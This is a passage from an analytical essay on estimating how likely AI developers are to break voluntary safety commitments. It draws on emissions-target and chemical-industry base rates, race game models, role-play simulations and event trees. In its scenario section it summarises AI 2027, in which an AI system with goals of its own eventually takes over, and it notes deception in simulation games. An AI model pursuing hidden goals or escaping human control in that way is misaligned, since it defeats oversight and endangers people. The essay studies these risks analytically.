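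Of these companies, 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 (8.5%) missed them, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them without ever reporting that they had met them. Finnair, Finland's national airline, was in the last group. When 2020 arrived, its financial statements didn't mention that year's target, and it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

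The failure rate depends mostly on how one counts dropped targets, since some companies may have replaced theirs with more ambitious ones. Jiang and colleagues used disclosed emissions to check the dropped targets that were stated as absolute emissions cuts, and found that 63% of the companies would have missed them. If that share held for all 320 companies that dropped targets, which they don't claim, the overall failure rate would be about 28%. Counting every dropped target as a failure gives 39%.

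As a reference class for AI promises, this study has the advantage of including every company in the database that made this kind of promise, whether or not the company kept it, so it provides a denominator for the failure rate. The promises are also similar to AI developers' promises in some ways, since companies chose their own targets, reported their own progress and could drop a target without breaking any rule.

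AI developers may face similar incentives. Companies that announced targets got better media coverage and higher environmental ratings, but Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty from investors, the media or rating agencies for missing one. The press reported only three of the 88 misses. An AI developer might likewise get credit for publishing a framework and lose little by ignoring part of it, though journalists and watchdogs follow the leading AI developers much more closely.

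It's unclear how much that attention should lower the estimate. Companies with more media coverage of their emissions dropped fewer targets. But companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure dropped more, perhaps because dropping a target was less damaging than openly missing it. These are only correlations, but they suggest that pressure can change how companies fail as well as how often.

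The comparison has more serious weaknesses. Meeting an emissions target takes years of investment, and events outside the company's control can prevent it. AI promises should be easier to keep, since a developer can usually honor a promise not to release a model by withholding it. On the other hand, a company can spread the cost of cutting emissions over many years, while a developer that halts a model bears the cost all at once, when a rival may be about to release its own.

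The sample may also overstate how often companies meet their targets. Companies with 2020 targets had better environmental performance than others in the database, they reported their own results, and the study excluded companies that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether.

### The chemical industry's code

The chemical industry provides a different kind of evidence, on whether joining a voluntary programme changes what a company does. In 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and during the 1980s the share of the American public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created Responsible Care, a code covering pollution, safety and emergency planning. Nash, who studied trade-association codes for the National Academies, observes that they have emerged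 in industries the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

All members of the association had to adopt the code, but each set its own goals and assessed its own progress. Members didn't need outside verification, and the association had never expelled one for falling short. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. American law had required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987, which gave them unusually good data. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies through 1996. The programme had 130 members in 1990 and 160 by the end of the study period. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.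 Then they measured how fast members and non-members improved on this measure from year to year.

Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year. The gap was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation of companies' annual changes, which was about 0.4. Members had also started out dirtier than comparable companies. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but since 1990 members had improved no faster than before, while non-members had sped up.

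King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that controls for permanent differences between companies. It found no significant effect, although the estimate still pointed towards slower improvement. The test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore warn against concluding that the programme made members worse, and are more confident that it didn't make them better. The gap could also be explained by members reporting their emissions more carefully from the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

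These results don't provide a failure rate, because the code asked for continuing reductions without saying how large they should be. A company could improve slowly and still comply. The results do give a forecaster a reason not to lower her estimate for a developer just because it has joined an industry body or published a framework. The high scores of Frontier Model Forum members on the White House commitments are only weak evidence for lowering it, since they may reflect better documentation.

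Responsible Care resembles the AI commitments in that members set their own goals and judged their own compliance, much as developers choose their own thresholds and run their own tests. In both industries, a scandal at one company could damage the reputation of all the others. The main differences are that the chemical industry had hundreds of small companies unknown to the public, and that its pollution was measurable. Outsiders can't repeat the study for AI because there is no public register of safeguards.

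American nuclear power might be an equally good comparison, and it suggests the opposite. After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which King and Lenox, citing the scholar Joseph Rees, describe as highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute involved few companies, which competed little with one another, and a regulator backed it. It twice passed its findings to that regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete intensely, and until recently no regulator backed their promises. Competition and regulation seem to be the conditions that matter most, and on both, frontier AI has been closer to the chemical industry.

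The chemical code later changed. By 2002 its defenders could point to a new management system that replaced the old codes and a mandatory security programme with third-party checks (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King and Lenox's results therefore describe the earlier programme, which had no sanctions or outside checks. King has since argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes usually have both impartial evaluation and some outside power to discipline members. A forecaster should give the 1990s results less weight for any developer that accepts real outside checks.

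### Blending the outside record with the AI record

How a forecaster should combine the records depends on the kind of promise. A promise with a deadline is the simplest because the developer either meets it or doesn't, so the forecaster can use the share of promises missed instead of a yearly rate. Six of 16 Seoul signatories (38%) missed the deadline for a framework. If she counts the emissions study as ten extra promises with a 28% failure rate, the blended estimate is (2.8 + 6)/(10 + 16), or 34%. Using the 8.5% rate instead would give 26%, and the 39% rate would give 38%. The estimate is fairly stable because the 16 AI cases outweigh the ten added from the emissions study.

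A standing promise, such as keeping certain safeguards in place, needs a rate. The forecaster can treat the outside record as w imaginary developer-years in which failures occurred at the outside rate, m. The chance of at least one failure is then:

> 1 − ((w+T)/(w+T+h))^(wm+k)

The half failure disappears because the outside record replaces the weak prior. To get m from the emissions study, she has to assume how long the targets lasted. The table uses five years and combines the result with the illustrative AI record of three failures in 12 developer-years. The AI record alone gave 24%.

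| Which emissions targets count as failures | Share that failed | Chance per year, outside record only | Blended, w = 4 | Blended, w = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported misses | 8.5% | 2% | 17% | 12% |
| Reported misses and 63% of dropped targets | 28% | 6% | 18% | 14% |
| Reported misses and all dropped targets | 39% | 9% | 19% | 16% |

The weight, w, affects the result here more than the way of counting does. It expresses how much the forecaster thinks emissions targets resemble AI promises, and there is no formula for choosing it. But she has to discount the outside record somehow. At face value, 1,041 companies over five years amount to more than 5,000 company-years, and the blended answer would be about 6% regardless of what the AI developers had done. The result also depends on the assumption that targets last five years, and if they lasted ten, the 6% in the middle row would fall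 to about 3%.

A known weakness of this kind of blend is that it can give the outside rate too much weight when the AI record is short and disagrees sharply with that rate. Some reliability engineers use priors that have less influence when this happens.

For a halting rule, the estimate depends mostly on the outside record. If the rule has applied for one developer-year without a breach, and the emissions study gets a weight of 12, the chance of a breach in the next year is 2%, 6% or 8%, depending on how one counts the dropped targets. Under the Jeffreys prior, it is 29%. Almost all of the difference comes from assuming that halting a model is similar to cutting emissions. That assumption is hard to defend, because few companies in the emissions study faced anything like withholding their most valuable product while a competitor sold its own.

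## Estimating from incentives with game models, simulation and role-play

Developers have rarely had to keep a promise to halt, so their past conduct is little guide to whether they would. A forecaster can instead work out what a developer would gain or lose by keeping the promise, and assume that it will do whatever benefits it most. The method comes from the economics of crime, which assumes that offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and consequences of getting caught.

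### A promise that holds while it pays

On this view, a company will abandon its safety framework once following it does the company more harm than good. The company's leaders write the framework and can rewrite or ignore it, and following it requires little sacrifice until a model crosses a threshold.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as quoted by Gallagher. Training runs cost billions of dollars, and they argued that the investors and computing suppliers who fund them will not tolerate promises that cut into returns. Even a company that cares about safety faces this pressure, because it needs that money to stay at the frontier.

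An account from inside Anthropic supports part of this. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original framework, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But pressure on the judgement of whether a model has reached a threshold could cause a failure without anyone openly breaking a rule. Outsiders might see such a failure as an unrecognised crossing.

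Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and its chief scientist explained the decision by pointing to competitors. Gallagher treats this as a case of Hermle and Leicht's prediction coming true. The decision supports their prediction, but the prediction is hard to score. The passage Gallagher quotes gives no date or probability, and whenever a company keeps a promise, the prediction's defenders could say that the promise hasn't become inconvenient enough yet.

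### The go-ahead rule

A simple rule makes the argument more precise. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold and the required safeguards aren't ready. The developer can wait, or it can breach its commitment and release the model. Let B be its gain from releasing now, q the chance that outsiders discover the breach, L the loss if they do, and c the internal cost, which the developer pays even if nobody outside finds out. The developer goes ahead when

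> B > qL + c

The gain from breaking a commitment might include revenue and customers that would otherwise have gone to a rival. The loss might include fines, cancelled contracts and stricter regulation. Within the company, staff who objected might resign.

A forecaster doesn't know B, but she can assign it a probability distribution. Suppose L is 20, c is 2, and B is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, all in the same unit of money. If q is 0.3, going ahead has an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 + 2, or 8. B is above 8 in 60% of cases, so the developer has a 60% chance of going ahead. If q is 0.5, the expected cost rises to 12 and the chance drops to 40%.

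Both results are conditional on the model being over the threshold without its safeguards, so a developer's overall chance of a breach is lower.

Since the rule multiplies the chance of discovery, q, by the loss, L, doubling either one deters a developer equally. Enormous fines do little if nobody can detect a breach. Deterrence also depends on the developer's own estimate of q. If its leaders think q is 0.1 when it is really 0.5, they have an 80% chance of going ahead with the breach instead of 40%.

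Under this rule, a public record can also mislead. When q is 0.3, developers break their commitments in 60% of cases and outsiders discover 30% of those breaches, so 18% of cases end in a known breach. When q is 0.5, developers break their commitments in 40% of cases and 20% of cases end in a known breach. Better detection has cut breaches by a third, but a forecaster who counts only the known ones would think conduct had got slightly worse.

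A developer that sees the problem coming has a third option, to revise the commitment before it applies. Suppose that an open revision brings a loss of 6, through criticism and reduced trust, while a breach brings an expected loss of 8. The developer will then revise rather than breach, and will do so whenever B is above 6. The chance of a breach falls from 60% to zero, but the chance that the public gets a model without the promised safeguards rises to 70%.

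### When rivals are racing

The gain from an early release depends heavily on what rivals are doing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to develop the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

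A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, its payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The simplest case is one where teams don't know anybody's capability, including their own. If all n teams take precautions s and one of them cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth se, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

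> s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, teams take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − s.

The model also covers cases where each team knows its own capability and where all teams know everyone's. The table applies the formulas for all three cases with μ = 2, so the largest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If all teams know everyone's |
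|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Disaster also becomes more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts them to stay ahead. AI developers publish benchmark scores and release models often, so their situation is probably closest to the last column.

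The model doesn't include promises, but suppose five teams with an enmity of 1 had all promised full precautions. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team's best choice is a precaution level of 0.4. Every team then breaks its promise, but the chance of disaster is only 60%. A forecaster therefore can't use a race model's chance of disaster as the chance of a breach.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a more recent model that quantifies the pressure on each developer. In the model, three developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. It covers the period between the automation of machine-learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that reaches that AI earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe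 at any one developer destroys the value of all three.

Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard of catastrophe before a developer will accept it. If one rule bound all the developers, they would accept the delay when it reduced the hazard by at least r, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A developer that is racing demands a reduction of

> Nr + κ(N − 1)π

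where N is the number of developers, κ is how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The r is multiplied by N because each developer counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed creates. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing developer demands about 8.3% a month, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

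A voluntary pledge to go slowly would therefore not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up. If only one developer kept it, the other two would cut the share of their computing power they use for capability research only from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three slowed down. A promise can also lose some of its effect even when developers keep it. If all three raised the share of their computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, they would also race faster, and the risk would fall only to about 54%.

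Most of these numbers rest on judgement. The number of developers, the 75% risk and the 18 months that the period lasts at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the discount rate and the size of the prize, then chose κ so that racing developers would spend exactly 50% of their computing power on capability research. Because the model assumes this race, it can't show that developers race this fast, but it does show how strong the pull of the prize would have to be to explain such a race. If the assumed risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a racing developer demands a reduction of only 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's figure. If the risk is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

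### Promises backed by punishment

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a penalty for breaking a promise, which the two previous race models lack. Players race in pairs for a large prize. Developing safely slightly reduces a player's payoff in each round. Developing unsafely avoids that reduction and is 1.5 times as fast, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

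At that speed, if the risk of disaster is below 33%, a pair does better when both players are unsafe. Above about 78%, the danger is enough to make each player choose safety out of self-interest. In between, both would do better if both were safe, but each has a reason to be unsafe, so a promise could make a difference.

Before the race, each player can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment holds only if both agree. A player that then finds its partner cheating can punish it by slowing the partner's development, at some cost to its own speed. The players follow one of five strategies:

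- Commit, develop safely and punish a partner who cheats.
- Commit and develop safely, but leave the punishing to others.
- Commit and cheat.
- Refuse to commit, but develop safely anyway.
- Refuse to commit and develop unsafely.

Players with either of the first two strategies develop unsafely if their partner won't commit.

In Han and colleagues' model, players learn by imitation rather than working out the best strategy in advance. Players in a population of 100 compare payoffs and tend to copy those who are doing better. If another player's payoff is higher by d, the chance of copying that player's strategy is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β sets how strongly players respond to the difference. Occasionally a player tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues then calculated how much of the time each strategy would prevail in the long run.

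When the risk was low, players who openly refused to commit and developed unsafely were the most common. In the lower part of the middle range, players who committed and punished cheats became the most common. At higher risks, most players developed safely without any commitment. Some cheats survived when punishing them slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

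In this model, promises work if other players can see a breach and punish it heavily without losing much themselves. That is hard in AI because a developer has no obvious way to slow down a rival that breaks its word. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the rival's public reputation instead. This may be a weak penalty, since the study of corporate emissions targets found that companies that missed theirs suffered no significant harm.

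The commitments in the model also differ from most safety frameworks, which companies adopt without waiting for their rivals to agree. OpenAI's clause allowing weaker safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous AI system is closer to the model's conditional promises. All the payoffs are assumptions, and the results describe how common each strategy becomes after a long process of imitation. They don't give the chance that a particular developer breaks a promise next year.

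### Putting players in the developers' place

Some researchers have replaced the equations with players who make their own choices. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play a developer, a regulator and a user. In each game, all three players ran on the same model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, and each received a description of the game and its payoffs. The developer could follow the rules or break them, the regulator could enforce them or be lenient, and the user could trust the product or not.

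In the payoffs Buscemi and colleagues chose, when the user trusts the product, a developer gets 3.5 for following the rules. For breaking them, it gets 4 under a lenient regulator and 2.5 under a strict one. These payoffs fit the go-ahead rule with a gain of 0.5, a loss of 1.5 and no internal cost, so a developer with a trusting user should follow the rules when the chance of enforcement is above one third.

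The language models' choices often differed from the theory's predictions. An earlier mathematical version of the game usually ended with users trusting the product, developers breaking the rules and regulators not enforcing them. In single-round games, GPT-4o mostly withheld trust when playing a user and leaned towards enforcement when playing a regulator. When playing a developer, it sometimes followed the rules and sometimes broke them. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have combined the payoffs with what it had learned from its training data about real users, regulators and companies.

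The results also depended on the language model. When users could base their trust on the regulator's reputation, games played by GPT-4o moved towards trust, enforcement and safe development, but users played by Mistral still showed little trust. A forecaster could therefore have reached different conclusions about the same rules depending on which model they ran. The study also concerns compliance with regulation, so it is only indirect evidence about voluntary promises. A simulated developer faces no pressure from investors. If it behaves realistically, that may be because the model was trained on accounts of real developers, in which case the simulation adds little to the public record.

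People have played similar roles since 2018 in Intelligence Rising, a game in which they act as the governments of the United States and China and as AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. A specialist in drawing out expert judgement questioned the three lead facilitators about the patterns they had seen.

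The facilitators reported that the companies generally ended up racing each other. The companies emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally. Players found it hard to cooperate and usually did so only when a government forced them to, for example by nationalising companies. Deception was common even when players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety. Theft of model weights or secret algorithms was one of the most common events in all the games.

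The facilitators wrote "often" in their summary and gave no figure there. If they had counted and found, for example, that safety gave way in 30 of the 43 games, the resulting 70% would describe the game and couldn't serve as a base rate for real developers. The designers built Intelligence Rising around race conditions, so it can't show how often such conditions arise. A player who neglects safety loses nothing after the session, whereas a real executive might lose a career or face a lawsuit. The games also shared rules and facilitators, so they weren't 43 independent trials, and later players knew more about AI risk than earlier ones.

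*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which introduced the game, instead presents it as a way to explore plausible futures, find critical decision points and educate players. The game can show forecasters possibilities that the equations leave out, such as espionage or a government takeover. What players did internally also differed from what they told governments. This is a warning for anyone using the go-ahead rule, because if real developers behave the same way, the chance of discovery is lower than their public statements suggest.

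### Guessed payoffs, divided companies and costly delays

Nobody outside a developer knows its payoffs, and small changes in the assumed payoffs can greatly alter the forecast. In the illustrative case with q = 0.5, the chance of going ahead was 40%. If B can be as high as 40 instead of 20, the chance rises to 70%. If B lies between 5 and 15, a range with the same average as the original, the chance falls to 30%. A forecaster could defend any of these ranges.

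The modellers mostly accept this. Gan describes his numbers as a scenario, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model could be refined in many ways but think the simple version is enough to give useful insights. On this view, the models show which changes make failure more or less likely, even if they can't establish how likely it is. That is reasonable for the go-ahead rule, where a higher chance of discovery always makes a breach less attractive.

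In the more complicated models, even the direction of an effect can depend on a guessed parameter value. In the race model, when teams know only their own capability and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 19% to 44% if μ is 2, but lowers it slightly, from about 5% to 4%, if μ is 4.

The models also treat each company as a single decision-maker. At OpenAI, the advisory group, the leadership and the board committee all take part in release decisions, and each may see different gains and losses. Suppose a breach needs the consent of two groups, each with a 60% chance of agreeing. The chance that both agree is 36% if they decide independently and 60% if they always make the same decision. The internal cost, c, can in principle account for dissent, since staff who threaten to resign raise it, but the forecaster then has another number to guess.

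Some failures don't come from a decision. Anthropic, for example, probably didn't weigh the gains and losses before finishing a set of evaluations three days late. The go-ahead rule therefore fits deliberate breaches better than lapses, although incentives do affect how many people a company assigns to meeting its deadlines.

Companies sometimes keep promises when breaking them looks more profitable, which is the most direct evidence against the view. For example, most companies in the emissions study met their targets despite the weak penalty for missing them. Meeting some of those targets may have cost little or even saved money. But OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were clearly expensive, and a forecaster relying on Hermle and Leicht's argument would not have expected them.

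A modeller could answer that the break-in at Hugging Face had changed the payoffs. Journalists and senators were watching OpenAI closely, so it could expect outsiders to find another failure and punish it severely. A second incident might have harmed OpenAI more than the delay. This is plausible, but if a forecaster can adjust the payoffs after every surprise, the rule will fit any outcome and predict nothing. She can avoid this by writing down her ranges for B, q, L and c before the next release and not changing them afterwards.

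This use of the rule is most informative when a promise can fail in several ways and some are easier to see than others. The illustrative question about OpenAI in 2027, for example, covers both unpublished safeguards and safeguards that are not in operation. If the description of the safeguards is missing, the chance of discovery, q, is close to 1. If OpenAI published the description but left a safeguard switched off, outsiders might never know. With the illustrative payoffs, a developer has no chance of going ahead with the breach when q is 0.9 and an 80% chance when q is 0.1. Neither 0% nor 80% is a credible forecast, but the hidden breach is more likely as long as the gain and the other costs are similar.

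## Estimating from the chain of events with scenarios and event trees

When Norman Rasmussen led the *Reactor Safety Study* for American nuclear regulators in 1975, there had been almost no meltdowns from which to estimate their frequency. So his team broke a meltdown into a sequence of events, such as a pipe bursting and an emergency pump then failing to start, and estimated the probability of each event from records of how often pipes burst and pumps fail.

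A forecaster can apply this method to AI developers. She has almost no record of developers breaking a rule that requires them to halt, but she can find evidence on how fast models are improving, how well developers recognise dangerous capabilities, and how far along their safeguards are.

Splitting up the forecast also makes disagreements easier to settle. Two people who put the chance of failure at 10% and 35% may find, once they write down the steps, that they disagree only about whether the developer would hold back a finished model. News becomes easier to use too, because if a developer shows that its new filter works, the forecaster changes only her number for safeguards. Finally, the chain includes failures that nobody chose, which estimates based on incentives tend to leave out.

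### Writing the storylines

The forecaster first has to decide which sequences of events to consider. She can do this with scenario analysis, which military planners and later oil companies such as Shell developed. She picks the few uncertainties that matter most and writes a short, consistent story for each plausible combination of outcomes. For a promise to halt, the main uncertainties are probably how close the developer's rivals are, how fast capability is growing, and whether the safeguards will be ready.

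Two possible answers to each question give eight combinations, but they aren't equally plausible. When rivals are close, a developer tends to train and release models faster, which leaves less time to finish the safeguards. Two scenarios therefore account for much of the probability. In the calm scenario, the developer is well ahead, its models improve steadily, and its security staff finish their work at about the time the models require it. In the race scenario, a rival is a few weeks behind, AI is speeding up AI research, and a model reaches the threshold while the safeguards are half-built.

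The forecaster should also write down early signs that would show which story is coming true, choosing ones that are much more likely in one story than in the other. In the calm story, she might expect the developer to meet its safety goals ahead of schedule and spend months testing each model. In the race story, she might expect rivals to release models within days of each other, testing periods to shrink, and safety reports to appear after release. Executives praise safety in both stories, so their speeches are weak evidence.

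The best-known scenario about AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose most advanced system is doing most of its research by late 2027. Staff find evidence that the system has goals of its own. With a Chinese rival only months behind, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system. In one ending they keep using it with superficial fixes, and AI eventually takes over and wipes out humanity. In the other they restrict it, bring in outside researchers and build AI whose reasoning people can follow, and humans stay in control.

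Both endings start from the same technology, evidence and rival, so the difference between them comes from the decision whether to go ahead. The scenario also gives dates that readers can check. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI was speeding up AI research several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

But a story can't show how likely each ending is, and adding detail makes it more persuasive but less probable. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations for any reason. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, which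 can't be right, because the first group's estimate should also cover a break accompanied by an invasion.

### Putting probabilities on the branches

An event tree adds the missing probabilities. It branches wherever events could go more than one way, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A simple tree for a developer's promise has four:

- R is the chance that one of the developer's models reaches the threshold within the horizon, here twelve months.
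- D is the chance that the developer recognises this.
- N is the chance that the required safeguards aren't ready.
- G is the chance that the developer goes ahead anyway, knowing that the model is over the threshold and the safeguards aren't ready.

The developer can fail knowingly, or it can fail because it never noticed the crossing and so never applied the safeguards. The chance of failure is the sum of the two:

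> R·D·N·G + R·(1 − D)·N

G doesn't appear in the second term because a developer that hasn't noticed the problem has no decision to make. The table shows illustrative inputs for the two stories.

| | Calm | Race |
|---|---|---|
| R: a model reaches the threshold | 60% | 80% |
| D: the developer recognises it | 80% | 70% |
| N: safeguards aren't ready | 40% | 60% |
| G: the developer goes ahead | 30% | 60% |
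| Chance of a knowing failure | 5.8% | 20.2% |
| Chance of an unrecognised crossing without safeguards | 4.8% | 14.4% |
| Total chance of failure | 10.6% | 34.6% |

Out of 1,000 hypothetical developers in the calm story, 600 have models that reach the threshold, and 480 of those developers notice. Of the 480, 192 don't have their safeguards ready, and 58 of those 192 go ahead anyway. Of the 120 that don't notice, 48 lack the safeguards. The 58 and the 48 add up to 106 failures, or 10.6%.

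A developer that would never knowingly break its promise has a G of zero, but poor measurement would still give it a 4.8% chance of failure in the calm story and a 14.4% chance in the race. Finishing the safeguards early lowers the risk in both branches, so halving N halves the total chance of failure.

### Why averaging the inputs gives the wrong answer

Suppose the forecaster gives the calm story a 70% chance and the race story a 30% chance. The overall probability of failure is 0.7 × 10.6% + 0.3 × 34.6%, or 17.8%. Averaging the inputs first would understate it. The averages are 66% for R, 77% for D, 46% for N and 39% for G, and the formula then gives only 16.1%.

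Pressure from rivals makes a developer more likely to reach the threshold, less likely to recognise it, less likely to have safeguards ready and more likely to go ahead. Averaging each of these four inputs separately treats them as unrelated, when in fact they get worse together.

A more extreme example shows the effect more clearly. Suppose a failure needs two steps, each with a 10% chance in the calm story and a 90% chance in the race, and the stories are equally likely. Each step has an average chance of 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the chance of failure is 1% in the calm story and 81% in the race, so the correct answer is the average of those two, 41%.

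The race scenario accounts for 58% of the 17.8% chance of failure, even though the forecaster gives it only a 30% chance of being true. This makes early signs of a race useful. Suppose a sign appears in 60% of races and 20% of calm periods (illustrative numbers). Seeing it raises the chance of a race from 30% to 56%, and the chance of failure from 17.8% to 24%, with the inputs within each scenario unchanged.

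### Replacing single numbers with ranges

Few forecasters could explain why N should be 40% and not 35%. Monte Carlo simulation lets them enter a range for each input. A computer draws a value at random from each range, calculates the chance of failure, and repeats this thousands of times.

If each input in the calm story could be up to 20 percentage points higher or lower, with every value in that range equally likely, about 90% of the results fall between 4% and 20%. The average stays at 10.6% because the inputs vary independently and their errors cancel out. To include both stories, the computer can start each run by picking the calm story with 70% probability or the race story with 30%, then draw the inputs from ranges around that story's values. The average is then 17.8%, and 90% of the results fall between about 4% and 44%.

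Nearly three-quarters of the variance in that simulation comes from not knowing which scenario is true. A forecaster with limited time should therefore probably spend it looking for early signs of which one is true, rather than refining each input. If she has to give a single probability, the average is still the right choice, and the range shows how much new evidence could change it.

Researchers already model the misuse of AI in this way. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks and split each attack into steps. They asked experts how an AI model's score on cybersecurity benchmarks would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. They also put these questions to language models simulating experts, and combined the estimates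 using Monte Carlo simulation.

Benchmark scores give those estimates a measurable starting point. A forecaster can use similar scores for R, but no benchmark measures whether executives will go ahead with a release. She has to judge that from the developer's incentives, its past conduct or a panel of experts, and running a simulation thousands of times adds no information about G.

### Finding evidence for each step

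The main evidence for R is the measured pace of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, including results from unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If that pace continues, a capability two years away at the old pace would be about one year away, which could make a large difference to R over twelve months.

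Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two warnings from METR about this estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident about that either. Outside forecasts were lower. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

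To estimate D, the forecaster needs to know whether outsiders who see a developer's evidence reach the same conclusion as the developer. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse questions, and its own earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. The review suggests that D was lower than a reader of the February report would have assumed, but it doesn't show that Anthropic missed a crossing, because a developer can reach the right conclusion from weak evidence.

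Published safety goals are evidence about N, especially when they have a deadline. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in its goal of outdoing its bug bounty participants, but reported meeting it almost three months early. This should lower N for its chemical and biological safeguards. It is only weak evidence about N for protecting model weights from a hostile state, which is a different and probably harder problem.

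The evidence on G is mixed. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. A company with bills that large has a lot to lose by withholding a model. Thezvi concluded from the company's share-offering documents that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI helps build its next models, and that it won't slow down alone.

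Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a different picture in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. I would put more weight on the bills, which are contractual obligations, than on this account, which comes from the person with the most reason to give it. But Amodei also calls for legislation that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. G would probably fall if Congress adopted his proposal, because a developer that expects the law to slow its rivals too has less to lose by waiting.

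### Anthropic's research threshold

We can try the tree on a real case, because Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met one of its own thresholds, the one for the automation of AI research. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

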